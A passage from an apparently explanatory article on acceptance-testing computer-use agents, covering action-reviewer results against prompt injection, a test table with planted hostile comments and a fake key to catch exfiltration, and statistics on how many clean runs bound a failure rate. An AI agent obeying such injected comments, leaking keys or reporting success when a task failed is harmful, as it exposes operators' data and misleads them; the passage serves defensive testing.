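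In the same test, OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which checks actions before they run, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3%, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%. So an independent check helps most when the model is weak, which is a good reason to add one to an open-weight agent.

Researchers mostly test capability, repeatability and resistance to prompt injection separately. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeated OSWorld tasks without attacks, while Gray Swan measured attacks in its own scenarios. An operator can't multiply the two results because the tasks, harnesses and models differ.

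There is also reason to expect the three to conflict. In some OSWorld 2.0 workflows, a chat message changes the rules partway through, and the agent loses credit if it ignores the message. In an injection test, the agent fails if it obeys a hostile message. A model could therefore improve on the first test simply by trusting messages more, or on the second by trusting them less. Only a test that mixes genuine updates with hostile ones in the same mailbox would show whether the agent can tell them apart.

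### An acceptance test for one job

An operator can close many of these gaps for a single job, because the test only has to cover that job. A test for the spreadsheet task and its email to the accountant could look like this.

| Part | What to run | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Own tasks | Ten or more days' real figures, including a missing value, a very long table and a day when the source page is down | A wrong, missing or invented value, or a report of success when the page was down |
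| Own image | The VM, harness, model version and network rules intended for real use, with test accounts | Any difference from the real set-up that nobody has recorded |
| Repeated runs | Each day's figures several times, always from a clean desktop | Any failed run, even if the others succeed |
| Cosmetic changes | A different theme, window position, screen size or time zone, one at a time | A result that changes with the appearance |
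| Injected faults | A slow page, an expired login, a lost confirmation and a hostile comment | A duplicate row or email, or obedience to the comment |
| Side effects | A comparison of everything the agent could change, before and after | Any change that is not on the list of expected ones |

Each task's checker should first be run without an agent. Zhou and colleagues had to drop three Windows tasks because their checkers passed before the agent had done anything.

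Changing the desktop's appearance one item at a time identifies the cause of a failure. If the agent fails only when the browser covers the spreadsheet, the operator can set the window positions in the image instead of looking for a better model.

For each fault, the operator has to decide beforehand what the agent should do. A slow page should only delay the agent. If the login expires, the agent should stop and ask. If a confirmation is lost, it should check the Sent folder before trying again. The test should also include a genuine correction from the accountant alongside the hostile comment, so that an agent can't pass by ignoring every message.

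The hostile comment should contain a request to send a file to an address the operator owns, so that a successful attack does no harm. The approval step before Send should stay even if every test attack fails, because a real attacker would adapt.

Checking for side effects mostly means comparing records. The operator can list every file with a digital fingerprint before and after the run, then compare the lists, along with the Sent folder, the accounting system's change history, the proxy's log and the free disk space. The operator can also leave a fake key in a file the job doesn't need, then search the sent mail and finished files for it. The proxy's log can reveal the key too, if the proxy decrypts traffic.

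### How many runs are enough

If a job fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
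| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | Just under 1% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the operator needs about 473 runs in total to show the same thing. A job that runs on 250 evenings a year with a failure rate of exactly 1% would still average two or three failures a year, with a 92% chance of at least one. The operator therefore has to keep running the check on the saved file after the test ends.

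The formula assumes independent runs. Running the agent 300 times on one evening's figures can show that it handles that evening, but gives little evidence that it can handle a table with a new column. Running it 30 times on each of ten different evenings is better, but still tests only ten examples of the figures it will process. If all ten go well, the agent could still be unable to handle as many as 26% of evenings.

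Restarting the count after a failure can also mislead. An agent that fails 5% of the time has almost a 5% chance of completing 60 runs in a row without a failure, so an operator who keeps starting again will eventually succeed. The count should restart only after someone has made a change to fix the failure, and the record should include the abandoned attempts.

Running a short job 300 times is affordable. The earlier estimate for a 50-step run, with caching, was the equivalent of 259,000 full-price tokens for screenshots. At $10 per million tokens, 300 runs would cost about $780. If each run takes ten minutes, ten desktops can finish them in five hours. For a workflow that costs $72 and takes 40 minutes per run, the same test would cost more than $21,000, and few operators would pay for it.

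A plan with less up-front testing starts with ten runs, which have a 94% chance of exposing a fault that occurs a quarter of the time. Sixty clean runs then put the failure rate below 5%. After that, the agent can start real work while a person checks every result, and those runs count towards the 300 as long as nothing changes.

A new model or harness is reason to repeat the whole test. After a smaller update, 30 runs have about a 96% chance of revealing a new fault that affects one run in ten.
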